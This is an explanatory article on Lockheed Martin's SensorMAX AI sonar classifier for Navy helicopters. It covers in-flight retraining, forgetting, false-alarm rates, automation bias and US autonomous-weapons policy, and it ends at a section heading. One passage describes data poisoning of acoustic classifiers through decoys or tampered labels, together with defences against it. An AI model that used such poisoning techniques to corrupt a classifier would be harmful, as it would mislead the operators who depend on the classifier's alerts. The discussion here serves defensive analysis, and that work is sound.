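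The neural network did not beat line-matching at naming the ship. This result is relevant to SensorMAX, which is meant to preserve the skill of people who read those lines by eye, but Tyagi compared two programs and did not test a human analyst.

### Why results from merchant ships transfer only partly to submarines

All these experiments used surface vessels, nearly all of them civilian. Cao and colleagues' collection of about 1.1 million clips has 24 AIS labels, but none for submarines. The nearest is "military", with 3,834 clips, or less than 11 hours. A submerged submarine sends no AIS messages, so the usual way of labelling ocean recordings cannot identify one, and navies keep their own recordings of submarines secret. Lockheed Martin may well have had access to such recordings through its work for the Navy. If so, its classifiers had better recordings to learn from than any described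 here, but outsiders cannot check how accurate they are.

Submarines are also much quieter than merchant ships. If a submarine is 30 dB quieter than a freighter, then under spherical spreading it would have to be about 63 metres from the hydrophone to sound as loud as the freighter does at 2 km. The ships in DeepShip and UniqueShip were all within 2 km, so the models learnt from louder signals than a submarine would usually produce at the hydrophone.

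The public tests are easier still because of how researchers define background noise. Hashemi and colleagues counted a clip as background only if no ship was within 8 km, and counted a ship as present only within 2 km. Cao and colleagues excluded periods when the nearest ship was between 2 and 50 km away. These exclusions made sense, because distant ships would have made the labels less reliable. But they meant the models were trained and tested only on ships close by and on water with no ship near, and not on the faint sound in between, where a submarine is most likely to be. UniqueShip also leaves out any recording with two ships close to the hydrophone, whereas a buoy near a naval exercise may pick up several at once.

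Accuracy also depends on equipment and location. When Cao and colleagues gave one of their models extra training recordings from the same hydrophones as the test, its average accuracy rose by 2.5 points. Extra recordings from other hydrophones raised it by 0.3. Scores varied too much between runs for either figure to be firm, but the difference is consistent with the finding that features strongly reflect the recording they come from. A sonobuoy drifting off Hawaii differs from a fixed hydrophone near Vancouver in both equipment and location.

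The Navy's task may be easier in some ways than those in the published tests. Telling a nuclear submarine's turbines from a freighter's diesel could be easier than telling a cargo ship from a tanker, if the buoy picks up enough of either sound. The crew may only need to separate submarines from everything else, and they have several buoys and plenty of time. SensorMAX's accuracy could therefore be higher or lower than any of the published percentages, so none of them can be used as an estimate of it.

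The finding about variety poses a harder problem. Hashemi and colleagues could use recordings of thousands of merchant ships. Any navy has far fewer submarines to record, and a rival's newest class may have only one or two boats at sea. A classifier trained on recordings of one boat on a single day has little to help it distinguish the sound of the class from the effects of that particular boat, its speed and the weather.

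Training and testing on the same boat is appropriate if a crew labels a submarine at noon and wants the software to pick it up again at two o'clock. If the Navy wants software that recognises another boat of the same class in another ocean, only a test on a boat whose recordings were not in the training data can show that it works. The RIMPAC flights seem to have had a single submarine as their target, so they could show whether the software can find the same boat again, but not whether it can recognise a different one.

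## Retraining the classifier during a flight

A submarine may sound different within a couple of hours. Military & Aerospace Electronics lists ocean conditions, the vessel itself and sensor performance among the reasons signatures vary. With a conventional classifier, engineers would collect new recordings and issue a new version months later. SensorMAX lets people on the ground retrain the classifier while the helicopter is still flying.

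### Capture, label, retrain, deploy

Lockheed Martin divides the process into four steps. The capture step starts at the buoys, which send sound to the helicopter by radio. SensorMAX processes the sound for the crew and sends information to a ground station. The company does not say whether this information is raw sound, spectrograms or the features that the large model computes.

In the second step, a person labels the sound. The company writes that "system operators" do this "when a new target is identified", but doesn't say who identifies it. The classifier can't, because it can only assign labels it already has. The new label has to come from someone reading the waterfall display, or from other evidence such as a periscope sighting, a magnetic detection or the echo from an active buoy. In an exercise, the organisers can also tell the operators where the submarine was.

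Ground operators then retrain the classifier. If SensorMAX combines a large fixed model with a small final layer, as the public statements suggest, retraining changes only the weights in that layer. Take the earlier example of a sound that scores 2.0 for "submarine", 1.0 for "freighter" and 0.1 for "whale", and suppose that it is new to the classifier. The operators add a fourth label, "contact A", with all its weights at zero, so its score is 0. Softmax turns the four scores into 61, 22, 9 and 8 per cent. The right answer is 100 per cent for contact A and nothing for the others, and training moves every weight a little way towards it:

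change in weight = step size × (correct probability − predicted probability) × feature

The difference is +0.92 for contact A and −0.61 for "submarine", so features that are strong in the new sound start to raise contact A's score and lower the score for "submarine". The computer repeats this many times for every new clip, until contact A gets the highest score on sounds like these.

In the last step, the ground station sends what the company calls a "small update packet" to the helicopter over an encrypted link. The announcement also mentions transmission to "the fleet", so other aircraft or ships may have received updates.

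Published accounts differ on how much of the four-step loop fits into five minutes. Lockheed Martin's announcement gives "under 5 minutes per iteration" for retraining the model, which is only one step. Naval Technology and the contracting news site ExecutiveBiz apply the figure to the whole loop. Military Times' *US Navy tests AI powered submarine hunter* (2026) uses "each retraining cycle" and Military & Aerospace Electronics uses "classifier updates", either of which could mean one step or all four. These reports rely on the company's statements, so the announcement's wording is the better guide. Labelling and transmission probably take additional time.

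Computing time did not limit the number of updates in Hawaii. The developers told Laird that they retrained the model two or three times in a four-hour flight. At five minutes each, the updates took at most 15 minutes of the flight. The rest of the time presumably went on searching, choosing which sounds to add, and labelling them.

### How the loop got faster

Two years before RIMPAC, Richard Whitfield described the team's working method in an interview with Laird (2024), *Leveraging Training to Shape Payload Innovations*. Since about spring 2023, the helicopter programme had been bringing aircrews into its research at the start. It aimed to turn a concept into a working prototype in 15 to 18 months, and the company could drop the idea at nine months. Flight time is one of the largest costs in this kind of research, and during an exercise the helicopters are flying anyway.

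SensorMAX had its first real test, against a training target, in 2024 at Resolute Hunter, an exercise that the Naval Aviation Warfighting Development Center hosts twice a year. Carberry (2024), writing for the Marine Corps, describes it as the Pentagon's only exercise dedicated to battle management, command and control, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The test was probably in the autumn. Laird met the Lockheed Martin team at the centre that October, and a photograph dated 6 November shows Navy personnel helping to install a company prototype for the exercise in an MH-60S, a sister aircraft of the MH-60R.

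At that stage the helicopter had to land for every update. Someone carried the recordings on a storage device into a secure room, where the team retrained the model, and then brought the new version back out. Whitfield said the team shortened the process to 37 minutes, with the rotors still turning.

That figure seems to leave out the flight to and from the search area. If the buoys are 60 nautical miles away and the helicopter flies at 120 knots, the round trip adds an hour, and the crew returns with the new classifier after 97 minutes. A submarine moving at 10 knots would have gone 30 km by then, compared with about 1.5 km in five minutes. The fair comparison is with the full airborne loop, but nobody has published a time for that.

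The team next took the software to UNITAS, a multinational naval exercise, and sent the data over a mesh network, in which radios can relay data for one another until it reaches the ground station. The helicopter no longer had to land to hand over its recordings. Laird gives no year, but the 2025 exercise fits the order of events. It opened on 15 September, according to the U.S. 4th Fleet, and Diálogo Américas' *UNITAS 2025 kicks off* gives 6 October as the end of operations off the US East Coast.

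The network proved inadequate at another exercise the following May, which by the same reasoning was May 2026. Rob Ziemba, the senior manager who spoke to Laird alongside Whitfield, did not name the exercise and called the submarine only "another target". It is also unclear whether the network was too slow, too unreliable or unsuitable in some other way. Software engineers the company had sent with the team rewrote the data pipeline overnight between flights. With the new version, operators could reach the helicopter's mission computer, label data as it came in, retrain the model and send it back to the aircraft during the flight.

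The complete airborne loop was therefore about two months old when the helicopters flew at RIMPAC. Ziemba told Laird that "we're improving performance during the flight", but did not give measurements of performance before and after an update.

The developers also hoped to retrain the helicopter's model on sound from a different kind of sensor, a low-frequency array on a Wave Glider, an uncrewed surface vehicle made by Liquid Robotics. Administrative restrictions stopped them from completing that demonstration on the RIMPAC range. Whitfield is convinced that it would work, based on system checks and data from UNITAS. Public research gives some reason for caution, because the features that audio models compute depend strongly on the recording equipment. A classifier trained on a submarine's sound from the array may not recognise it through a sonobuoy.

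### Moving data between classification levels

Recordings of submarines are secret, and the Navy keeps networks of different classification levels apart so that secret data can't leak into a less protected system. This makes it harder to retrain the classifier quickly, because the sound may have to pass from the helicopter's systems to a network at another level, and the new classifier has to come back. In 2024 the team worked around this by carrying the data into a secure room.

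A cross-domain solution does this electronically. It connects networks of different security levels and checks everything that crosses against fixed rules, for example on file type, contents and destination. Lockheed Martin bought one from Fuse, a small company. Ziemba told Laird that this work is outside Lockheed Martin's core expertise, and that Fuse's existing product was quicker to deploy than Lockheed Martin's own options.

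The Navy had paid for such a product earlier. Navy SBIR/STTR Transition Program's *Small Space, Weight, and Power (SWaP) Multilevel Security Cross-Domain Solution* describes a contract with Fuse Integration, Inc. that was due to end in December 2022. Fuse's single rugged unit handles several classification levels, at Secret and above, whereas conventional equipment needs a separate device for each level. It is specified to use 88 watts, about as much as an old-fashioned light bulb. It was intended for the E-2D Advanced Hawkeye, a radar plane, though the record says other military aircraft could use it too. The record does not mention SensorMAX, so the device at RIMPAC may have been this one, a later version or something else.

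A small classifier probably also makes updates easier to check. If an update always consists of a few thousand numbers in a fixed order, a program can confirm that the file has the right length and that every number is within a plausible range. Making sure that nothing is hidden in a large package of new software is much harder.

### What fits through the radio link

Lockheed Martin has not published the speed of the link. If it carried 100 kilobits per second, a 0.63 MB classifier would take about 50 seconds to send, and a 936 MB model would take nearly 21 hours, five times as long as the flight. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a network between these two sizes that recognises radar signals.

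| What the ground station sends | Size | Time at 100 kilobits per second | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A final layer with 768 features and 4 labels | 0.012 MB | 1 second | 0.01 seconds |
| The complete small network of Soti and colleagues | 0.63 MB | 50 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| The radar network of Rabie and colleagues | 14.8 MB | 20 minutes | 12 seconds |
| The fine-tuned speech model of Huang and colleagues | 936 MB | 20.8 hours | 12.5 minutes |

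Real transfers take longer because radios resend lost data and add extra bits to correct errors. Even so, a small classifier can be sent during a short spell of good reception, which is useful if an opponent is jamming the link or the helicopter keeps moving out of range.

Sending sound to the ground is harder than sending the classifier back. One channel sampled 16,000 times per second at two bytes per sample produces 256 kilobits per second, more than twice what the link in this example can carry. A ten-minute recording from one buoy would take 26 minutes to send, and live sound from eight buoys would need about 2 megabits per second.

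The helicopter could send less data. A spectrogram like the one Soti and colleagues used, with 60,800 values for every five seconds and one byte per value, needs 97 kilobits per second. The link could barely carry one buoy's spectrogram live. If the large model runs on the helicopter and sends 768 features per five-second clip, at four bytes each, all eight buoys need only 39 kilobits per second. Operators could retrain a final layer from those features alone, but they would need a spectrogram or some sound to label the clips. A sensible design might send features all the time and spectrograms on request. Whether SensorMAX does this is not public.

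### Wrong labels and too few examples

An operator who mistakes a trawler's pump for a submarine's will teach the classifier to raise an alert for similar trawlers. The mistake may show up when the software flags a vessel whose AIS broadcast identifies it as a fishing boat. Mistaking a submarine's pump for a trawler's is more dangerous and harder to notice, because the classifier will learn not to raise an alert for similar submarines.

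A label can also be right for the recording but wrong for many of its clips. Suppose an operator marks ten minutes as "submarine", but the submarine is audible for only six. Of the 120 five-second clips, 48 then contain only other sounds from the sea, and the retrained classifier may raise alerts when no submarine is there. To guard against this, the operator can mark the exact stretch where the line is visible, and a second person can label the same stretch without seeing the first answer. Requiring evidence other than the sound also helps. Each of these checks takes time, which makes them tempting to skip when the goal is a fast update.

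Even if the labels are correct, there may be too few examples. A final layer with 768 features has 769 adjustable numbers for each label. With only 120 clips, some set of weights will almost always classify every clip as labelled, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training clips is therefore no evidence that the classifier has learnt anything about the submarine.

Testing on clips set aside from the same ten minutes doesn't solve the problem, because data leakage inflates the score, as it does in published results on merchant ships. The software could still fail to recognise the submarine when it changes speed or when the crew hears it through another buoy. A better test during a flight would be to train on sound from some buoys and test on sound from others, or to train on the first contact and test on the next. If there has been only one contact through one buoy, the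 operators can still send the update, but the crew ought to know how little data it is based on.

### Forgetting older sounds

Retraining can also make the classifier worse at identifying sounds it was already trained on. In the example with contact A, every training step lowered the weights that the new sound shared with "submarine", "freighter" and "whale". If the training data contain only the new sound, no later step raises those weights again, and the classifier may begin to label other submarines as contact A. The crew would see the software misidentify sounds that it had classified correctly an hour earlier. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe.

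Rabie and colleagues, at Loughborough University, measured how bad it can get. They took 54 types of radar signal from four public collections, nearly all of it simulated, and taught them to a neural network in ten batches of five or six types. After the last batch they tested the network on all 54 types. The scores here are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100:

| What the network trained on at each stage | One pass through the data | Five passes |
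|---|---|---|
| The new batch only | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| The new batch and a small store of older examples | 33.1 | 40.5 |
| The same idea with the best combination of refinements | 41.1 | 48.2 |
| All the data so far | 69.8 | 72.5 |

A network trained only on new signals could then recognize almost none of the old ones. Mixing in stored examples of older signals, a method called replay, recovered about half of the loss. The store held 5,120 examples, or about 95 of each type by the end. Several techniques that keep no old data, and instead discourage changes to the parameters that mattered for earlier batches, did little better than no protection.

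Those networks could change all their parameters, whereas SensorMAX probably changes only a few. Casciotti and Mesaros (2026), in *Investigating catastrophic forgetting in sound event classification*, tested a design closer to SensorMAX's. They taught a network 30 kinds of everyday sound and then added 20 more, in four rounds of five, without reusing the earlier recordings. They measured its performance by mean average precision, which rates from 0 to 100 how well a model ranks clips that contain a sound above clips that don't.

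When everything except the final layer was frozen after the first round, performance on earlier sounds fell by half a point or less. When other parts of the network could still change, most of the protective methods tested lost 10 to 22 points. The frozen version also learnt the new sounds better than any other method, though it stayed 5 to 9 points behind a model trained on all the sounds at once.

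This is encouraging for a system that retrains only a final layer, but their design also made forgetting less likely. It scored each label independently, because several sounds can occur in one clip, and later rounds of training counted errors only on the new labels, so the older labels' weights were unlikely to change much. With softmax, all the scores must add up to 100 per cent, so a higher score for a new label lowers the others and can cause the classifier to mislabel older sounds. All the recordings in each test also came from one collection, and Casciotti and Mesaros limit their conclusion to sounds of that kind. Recordings from a new ocean or a new type of buoy would be a harder case.

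If the large model stays fixed, the ground station can simply keep the features of old clips and retrain the final layer on old and new clips together every time. With 768 four-byte features per clip, the features of 100,000 clips take up about 307 MB, which fits easily on a laptop. The helicopter doesn't need this archive, since the ground station sends only the finished layer back over the link.

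### Different versions on different aircraft

If the ground station sends an update while one of two helicopters is out of radio range, the crews may see different labels for the same sound. Suppose the crew with the update tracks contact A under a newly added label, then hands it over to the second crew, whose software lacks that label. The second crew's display may show a freighter, and they could conclude that they are listening to the wrong vessel.

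The ground station can prevent confusion by numbering every version of the classifier, having each helicopter report which one it has installed, and attaching the number to every alert. It also needs to record which version of the large model each classifier was trained for. The meaning of the 768 features depends on that version, so a classifier's weights would give meaningless results with a different one. The helicopter's software should reject any classifier that doesn't match its version of the large model.

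### Misleading sounds

Submarine crews have long used decoys to confuse people listening for them. A decoy works against an unchanging classifier only while the decoy is making noise. But if operators label its sound as a real submarine and retrain the classifier on it, the effect lasts until somebody finds the error. Researchers call deliberate interference with a model's training examples "data poisoning."

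The damage can be hard to see in an overall score. Using recordings of road traffic, Dahme (2025) showed in *Poisoned Acoustics* that a classifier can fail on one rare type of vehicle while its total accuracy barely changes. Honest mistakes can have the same effect. If submarines make up 2 per cent of the test clips, a classifier that misses every one loses at most two percentage points of accuracy. Testers therefore need a separate result for each label. Dahme also recommends digitally signed records of the training data, so that nobody can alter a label unnoticed.

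Another defence is to filter the examples before training. Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification*, grouped recordings of spoken words by how they sounded, ignoring the labels, and then discarded those whose label differed from most others in their group. In their main test, this removed more than 99 per cent of the tampered recordings and about 5 per cent of the good ones. But the method needs many trustworthy examples for comparison, and there are none for a submarine that nobody has recorded before. The filter might discard the new submarine's recordings as suspicious, or put them in a group of their own where every label came from the same operator.

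In both experiments, the attacker could change the training data directly. A submarine's crew can normally only influence the sounds the buoys pick up, and would have to deceive a human operator as well as the software. The results show why the Navy should protect its recordings and labels, but they don't show how likely a crew's deception is to work at sea.

### Checking an update before release

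Before sending an update, the ground station can run the old and new classifiers on the same archive of sounds that neither has trained on, and compare their results for each label. The new classifier should recognise contact A without getting worse on any other label by more than a limit the Navy set in advance. The archive also needs plenty of recordings without submarines, to measure false alarms.

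Testing the retrained classifier for false alarms takes a manageable amount of recorded sound. Eight buoys with one decision every five seconds make 5,760 decisions an hour. By a common statistical rule, if a test of *n* independent cases produces no errors, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 3 divided by *n*. To show that false alarms average less than one an hour, the classifier must therefore process 17,280 submarine-free clips without an alert, which is 24 hours of sound from one buoy. In practice it would need more, because neighbouring clips resemble each other. With stored features and four labels, the test takes about 53 million multiplications, which a graphics card finishes in less than a second, so it would hardly slow the retraining loop. It is harder to assemble an archive that resembles the water, shipping and wildlife around the helicopter that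 day.

The new classifier could then run in the background on the helicopter for a few minutes while the crew still sees the old one's classifications. Operators would compare the two before switching over. If the new version performs badly later, the crew needs a way to roll back to the previous one. The helicopter can keep old versions on board, since a hundred classifiers of 0.63 MB take up only 63 MB, and the command to switch back is short enough to get through a very poor link.

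Lockheed Martin's product page describes SensorMAX as "provenance-tracked" with "full data pedigree", which suggests that the company records where its training data come from. The page does not specify whether those records cover sounds that operators label during a flight. None of the public accounts of RIMPAC describes the tests an update had to pass, who approved it, or whether the crew could reject it and return to the previous version.

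## What the crew does with an alert

An MH-60R normally flies with two pilots and a sensor operator, who sits in the cabin behind them with the sonar and radar displays. When SensorMAX labels a sound as a submarine, the operator has to decide whether the label is correct.

Without the software, the operator has to find the sound as well as judge it. They scan the waterfall displays for a faint line that persists, measure its frequency and look for related lines, such as multiples of a propeller's blade rate. They check whether other buoys pick up the same sound and whether the radar shows a ship in that direction. If these checks support a detection, they declare a contact, which navies grade as a possible, probable or certain submarine. The crew then looks for stronger evidence. They can lay more buoys around the position, use active sonar, fly over the area with a magnetic detector if the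 helicopter has one, or search for a periscope.

SensorMAX takes over much of the scanning. It processes every feed continuously, so the operator can concentrate on the sounds it flags. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that it does the checks that follow an alert.

Lockheed Martin says the interface lets a crew manage up to eight sonobuoy feeds at once, twice as many as older equipment. An operator who divides their attention evenly can give each of four feeds 15 seconds a minute, but each of eight feeds only 7.5 seconds, so the extra buoys are useful only if the software does much of the monitoring. The company has not published how many contacts crews found or missed with eight feeds. Military & Aerospace Electronics lists a lower workload among the benefits but gives no measurement of it. New equipment can also add work. Pentagon testers who assessed the MH-60R in 2005 judged it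 effective but found that its complex mission system and software faults significantly increased operators' workload.

### The instructor's "brain in a box"

The retirement of expert operators is only part of the problem the developers wanted to solve. Whitfield told Laird that the Navy also spent two decades focused on the Middle East, where submarines were not the main threat, and that skill in reading passive sonar declined. Whitfield said the project started with the question "How do we get Chris Moon's brain in a box?" Moon, an instructor at a Navy weapons school, has trained nearly every MH-60R sensor operator in a forty-year career, which must also include training crews of earlier helicopters.

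A classifier can learn only part of what Moon knows. It learns which sounds experts have labelled as which vessels, but not why an expert distrusts a particular line or where they would drop the next buoy to check it.

The software could also speed up the decline it was built to offset, because operators who mostly accept or reject labels get less practice at finding faint lines themselves. Retraining the software depends on people who can recognise an unfamiliar submarine, so a shortage of them would make it harder to retrain. The Navy could guard against this inexpensively by hiding the labels on some training flights until the operator has made their own call.

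### How many alerts are false

An alert's value to the crew depends on how often alerts are true. Even when the classifier is very accurate, surprisingly few of its alerts may be true. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose the software makes one decision for each five-second window of sound from each buoy. Eight buoys over a four-hour flight give 8 × 4 × 720 = 23,040 windows. If the software raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the windows without a submarine, the crew gets about 23 false alerts, or one every ten minutes. If a submarine is audible in 20 windows and the software catches 90 per cent of them, 18 of the 41 alerts, or 44 per cent, are real.

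Most flights will not meet a submarine. If one flight in ten does, ten flights produce about 230 false alerts and the same 18 true ones, so an operator who believed every alert would be right only 7 per cent of the time. The software correctly raises no alert for 99.9 per cent of the empty windows, but false alerts still outnumber true ones because submarines are rare. A test with equal numbers of submarine and non-submarine clips would hide this problem.

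The example treats each window as an independent trial, but in practice errors tend to repeat from one window to the next. A trawler's pump that resembles a submarine's in one window will probably still resemble it five seconds later. The 23 false alerts might therefore come in four or five bursts, which would take less time to investigate than 23 separate alerts. Misses can cluster in the same way. If the 20 windows were independent, the software would almost never miss a submarine in all of them, but it could do so if the classifier handles that submarine's sound badly.

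### Choosing a threshold

With a higher detection threshold, the software raises fewer false alarms but misses more of the fainter submarine sounds. The next table extends the example to two other thresholds, assuming that scores for submarine windows and empty windows both follow bell curves of the same width and that the distance between the curves doesn't change.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | False alerts per flight | Submarine windows caught, out of 20 | True share of alerts on a flight with a submarine | True share over ten flights, one with a submarine |
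|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 230 | 20 | 8% | 0.8% |
| Middle | 0.1% | 23 | 18 | 44% | 7% |
| High | 0.01% | 2 | 15 | 87% | 39% |

The high threshold looks best here because the submarine is audible in 20 windows, and catching 15 of them is plenty. If a submarine were audible in only two windows, and the chance of missing it in each were independent, the software would miss both about 1 per cent of the time at the middle threshold and nearly 7 per cent of the time at the high one.

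The right setting also depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose that missing a submarine is 50 times as bad as spending fuel, buoys and time on a false alert. Investigating is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is true exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. By that standard, alerts at the middle threshold are worth investigating even though 93 per cent of them are false, but those at the low threshold are not. A commander escorting an aircraft carrier in wartime would consider a miss much worse and might accept the low threshold, if the crew could keep up with an alert every minute.

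The crew needs better evidence before dropping a torpedo on an alert that has a 7 per cent chance of being true.

### Confirming a contact

One way to reduce false alerts is to wait for more sound. If the software raises an alert only when two of three successive windows pass the threshold, and the windows are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from one in a thousand to about three in a million. The crew would get one false alert in 14 flights, and the software would still catch 97 per cent of submarines that were audible throughout the three windows. But the calculation fails when one source causes several false alerts in a row. If half of all false alerts are followed by another in the next window, requiring two in a row still leaves about 12 of the original 23.

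Agreement between two buoys rules out electrical noise as the cause, because such noise in one buoy will not appear in another. Crossing their bearings also gives a position, and if radar shows a freighter there, the freighter probably caused the alert. However, both buoys can pick up the same misleading pump noise. A quiet submarine may also be within range of only one buoy, so requiring two to agree would discard some real contacts.

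Other sensors add a different kind of evidence. The crew could ping the position of each of the 248 alerts from ten flights, 18 of which are true. If 80 per cent of submarines and 5 per cent of false contacts return a convincing echo, about 14 true and 12 false alerts would remain, so 56 per cent would be true. A magnetic detector that responds to 70 per cent of the submarines and 2 per cent of the false contacts would then leave ten true alerts and, on average, a quarter of a false one. The crew could be about 98 per cent sure of a contact that passed both checks. However, they would have dropped eight of the 18 true alerts, and the crew of any submarine they pinged would know that someone was looking for it.

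These figures, which are also invented, assume that the checks go wrong for unrelated reasons. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a case from land combat in which several pieces of evidence agreed but were misleading. Ramos was leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. A sonar crew can make a similar mistake if a SensorMAX alert leads the operator to see a submarine's line in an ambiguous display, and the crew then counts the alert and the operator's opinion as two independent pieces of evidence.

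### Trusting an aid too much or too little

Psychologists have studied how people work with imperfect automatic monitors, mostly in simulated flying and combat tasks. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched for malfunctions and sometimes missed one. The system's reliability stayed the same for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers whose system had constant reliability were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it had missed. When volunteers only had to monitor, they caught malfunctions very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed.

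That result suggests that over-reliance comes partly from having other work to do. A sensor operator also has buoys to manage, a radar to watch and reports to make. The operator could be least likely to notice a classifier's misses after it has performed steadily for two hours.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without a computer aid in another simulated flight task. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who had it did worse at monitoring than those who did not. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. In a submarine hunt, the first error would be overlooking a line because the software had not flagged it, and the second would be accepting the label "submarine" when the radar showed a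 trawler.

False alarms, by contrast, lead people to ignore some alerts. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which a quarter, half or three quarters were true. Most volunteers responded to about the same share of alarms as were true. A sensor operator who did the same in the example above would check one alert in 14, even though the costs there made every alert worth checking.

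Telling people how reliable an automated aid is can help them decide when to trust it. For *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands asked 24 people to identify targets in a simulated battle with an imperfect aid, and told half of them its reliability. That half adjusted their decisions to the aid's reliability more appropriately than the others did. Keeping a crew informed is harder with SensorMAX, because each retraining can change the reliability of every label. The crew would need new reliability figures with each update, since the classifier's own percentages may be badly calibrated.

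The Navy could also insert recorded submarine sounds into a live feed during training and count how many the operator catches when the software gives no alert. Airport security services similarly add images of fictitious weapons to X-ray scans. The exercise would give operators practice and measure over-reliance in the people who will use the system. None of the experiments above involved sonar crews, who have far more training than most volunteers, so the size of the effect in an MH-60R crew is unknown.

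### Who decides on an attack

The public accounts describe SensorMAX labelling sounds for the crew, not aiming or releasing torpedoes. People decide whether to attack, under orders and rules of engagement, which set out when forces may use weapons. Even a correct identification of a submarine's class would not establish whose submarine it was or whether the crew had permission to attack it. Russia, China and India, for example, have all operated Kilo-class submarines.

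The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Under its latest confirmed text, from 2023, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from a person. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

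The policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". That phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article on the earlier version by the Washington think tank CSIS. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous ones do not.

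Whether the directive applies to SensorMAX depends on where the software runs. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, so it probably would not cover a copy that analysed recordings in a laboratory. But it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions on armed platforms with people on board, and the MH-60R carries torpedoes. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system also mentions "cuing potential targets to operators", which fairly describes a SensorMAX alert. The most natural reading is that an armed MH-60R with SensorMAX counts as a semi-autonomous weapon system. The Pentagon has not said so publicly, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says it has disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

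On that reading, the Navy could put the software into service without the senior review, but it would still have to test the system under realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary, train operators in its limits and complete a legal review. The display would also have to be easy for trained operators to understand. The directive calls for testing whether AI systems can be reprogrammed quickly on new data, and it requires suitable testing of changes made after the initial operational tests, to ensure they have not weakened critical safety features. It does not explain how to do that testing when operators retrain the classifier two or three times in one flight. The RIMPAC flights would not have needed approval for fielding in any case, because the directive's definition of fielding excludes exercises and experiments.

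A small change in use could move the system into the stricter category. Under the directive, an operator may select an individual target or a specific group, such as one flotilla, but a general type of target does not count as a specific group. If a crew told the software to release a torpedo at any submarine it recognised as belonging to a certain class, the software would be choosing the individual target, and the weapon system would be autonomous. If an operator picked the contact instead, the system would be semi-autonomous, even with the same classifier.

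The rule may have changed since the flights. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, dated 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, so the 2023 text was probably still in force in July. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, warning that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

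CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive's definition should include programs that select targets and direct weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. SensorMAX would not meet the core of that definition because it cannot engage targets. But the paper would also include any AI agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Read broadly, that might cover a classifier whose alert starts an attack.

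Congress could add its own requirements. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defence bill from June would require systems to record target selection data and logic, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses. For an aid like SensorMAX, useful records would include the sound, the classifier's version, the label and the operator's decision. Investigators could then tell whether a mistaken attack began with the software or the operator.

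### Whether speed leaves time for judgment

The directive depends on a person selecting the target, but an operator who approves every alert within seconds does so only formally. Critics of military AI worry that faster systems will lead to this, and Lockheed Martin's own statements give that worry some support. The company says that updating the classifier in flight "shortens detection-to-engagement time", and it advertises a faster "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. If commanders come to expect an attack within minutes of an alert, the crew may skip the second buoy or the ping. More feeds add to the pressure to skip these checks. At five minutes per check, the 23 false alerts in the example would take up nearly two hours of a four-hour flight.

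Earlier detection gives the crew more time to check an alert. Suppose a submarine will be close enough to attack a ship in 20 minutes, and the crew normally needs 12 minutes to detect it. That leaves eight minutes to confirm the contact and decide how to respond. If the software saved seven and a half minutes, as Whitfield told Fabey it did in an earlier trial, the crew would have 15 and a half. They could use the extra time to lay another buoy or ask whether a friendly submarine was in the area.

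Ramos's argument supports this use of the technology. Ramos opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat, but concedes that software that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in Afghanistan. Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered settings, including the open ocean. An empty sea is uncluttered on radar, but a sonobuoy near busy shipping picks up many overlapping sounds, and the submarine's is usually among the faintest.

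Both sides could be right about the same software, because the time a crew has for judgment depends on the deadline as well as on the speed of detection. If the submarine's approach sets the deadline, faster detection gives the crew more time. If a commander sets the deadline at a fixed number of minutes after the first alert, faster detection gives the crew no extra time, and a shorter deadline would leave them with less than before. The Navy could protect that time by specifying which checks a crew must complete before an attack, with exceptions for a submarine that is about to fire. It could also help protect that time by measuring in exercises how often crews reject a wrong alert, as well as how quickly they act on a right one.

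## Judging the claims made for the test

Lockheed Martin and its engineers say SensorMAX cut the time to a first detection by seven and a half minutes, finds and tracks submarines better than traditional methods, is ready for operations now, and can use data from many kinds of sensor. No public account gives the number of runs, misses or false alarms, the time crews needed without the software, the target's identity or the sea conditions.

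### Seven and a half minutes

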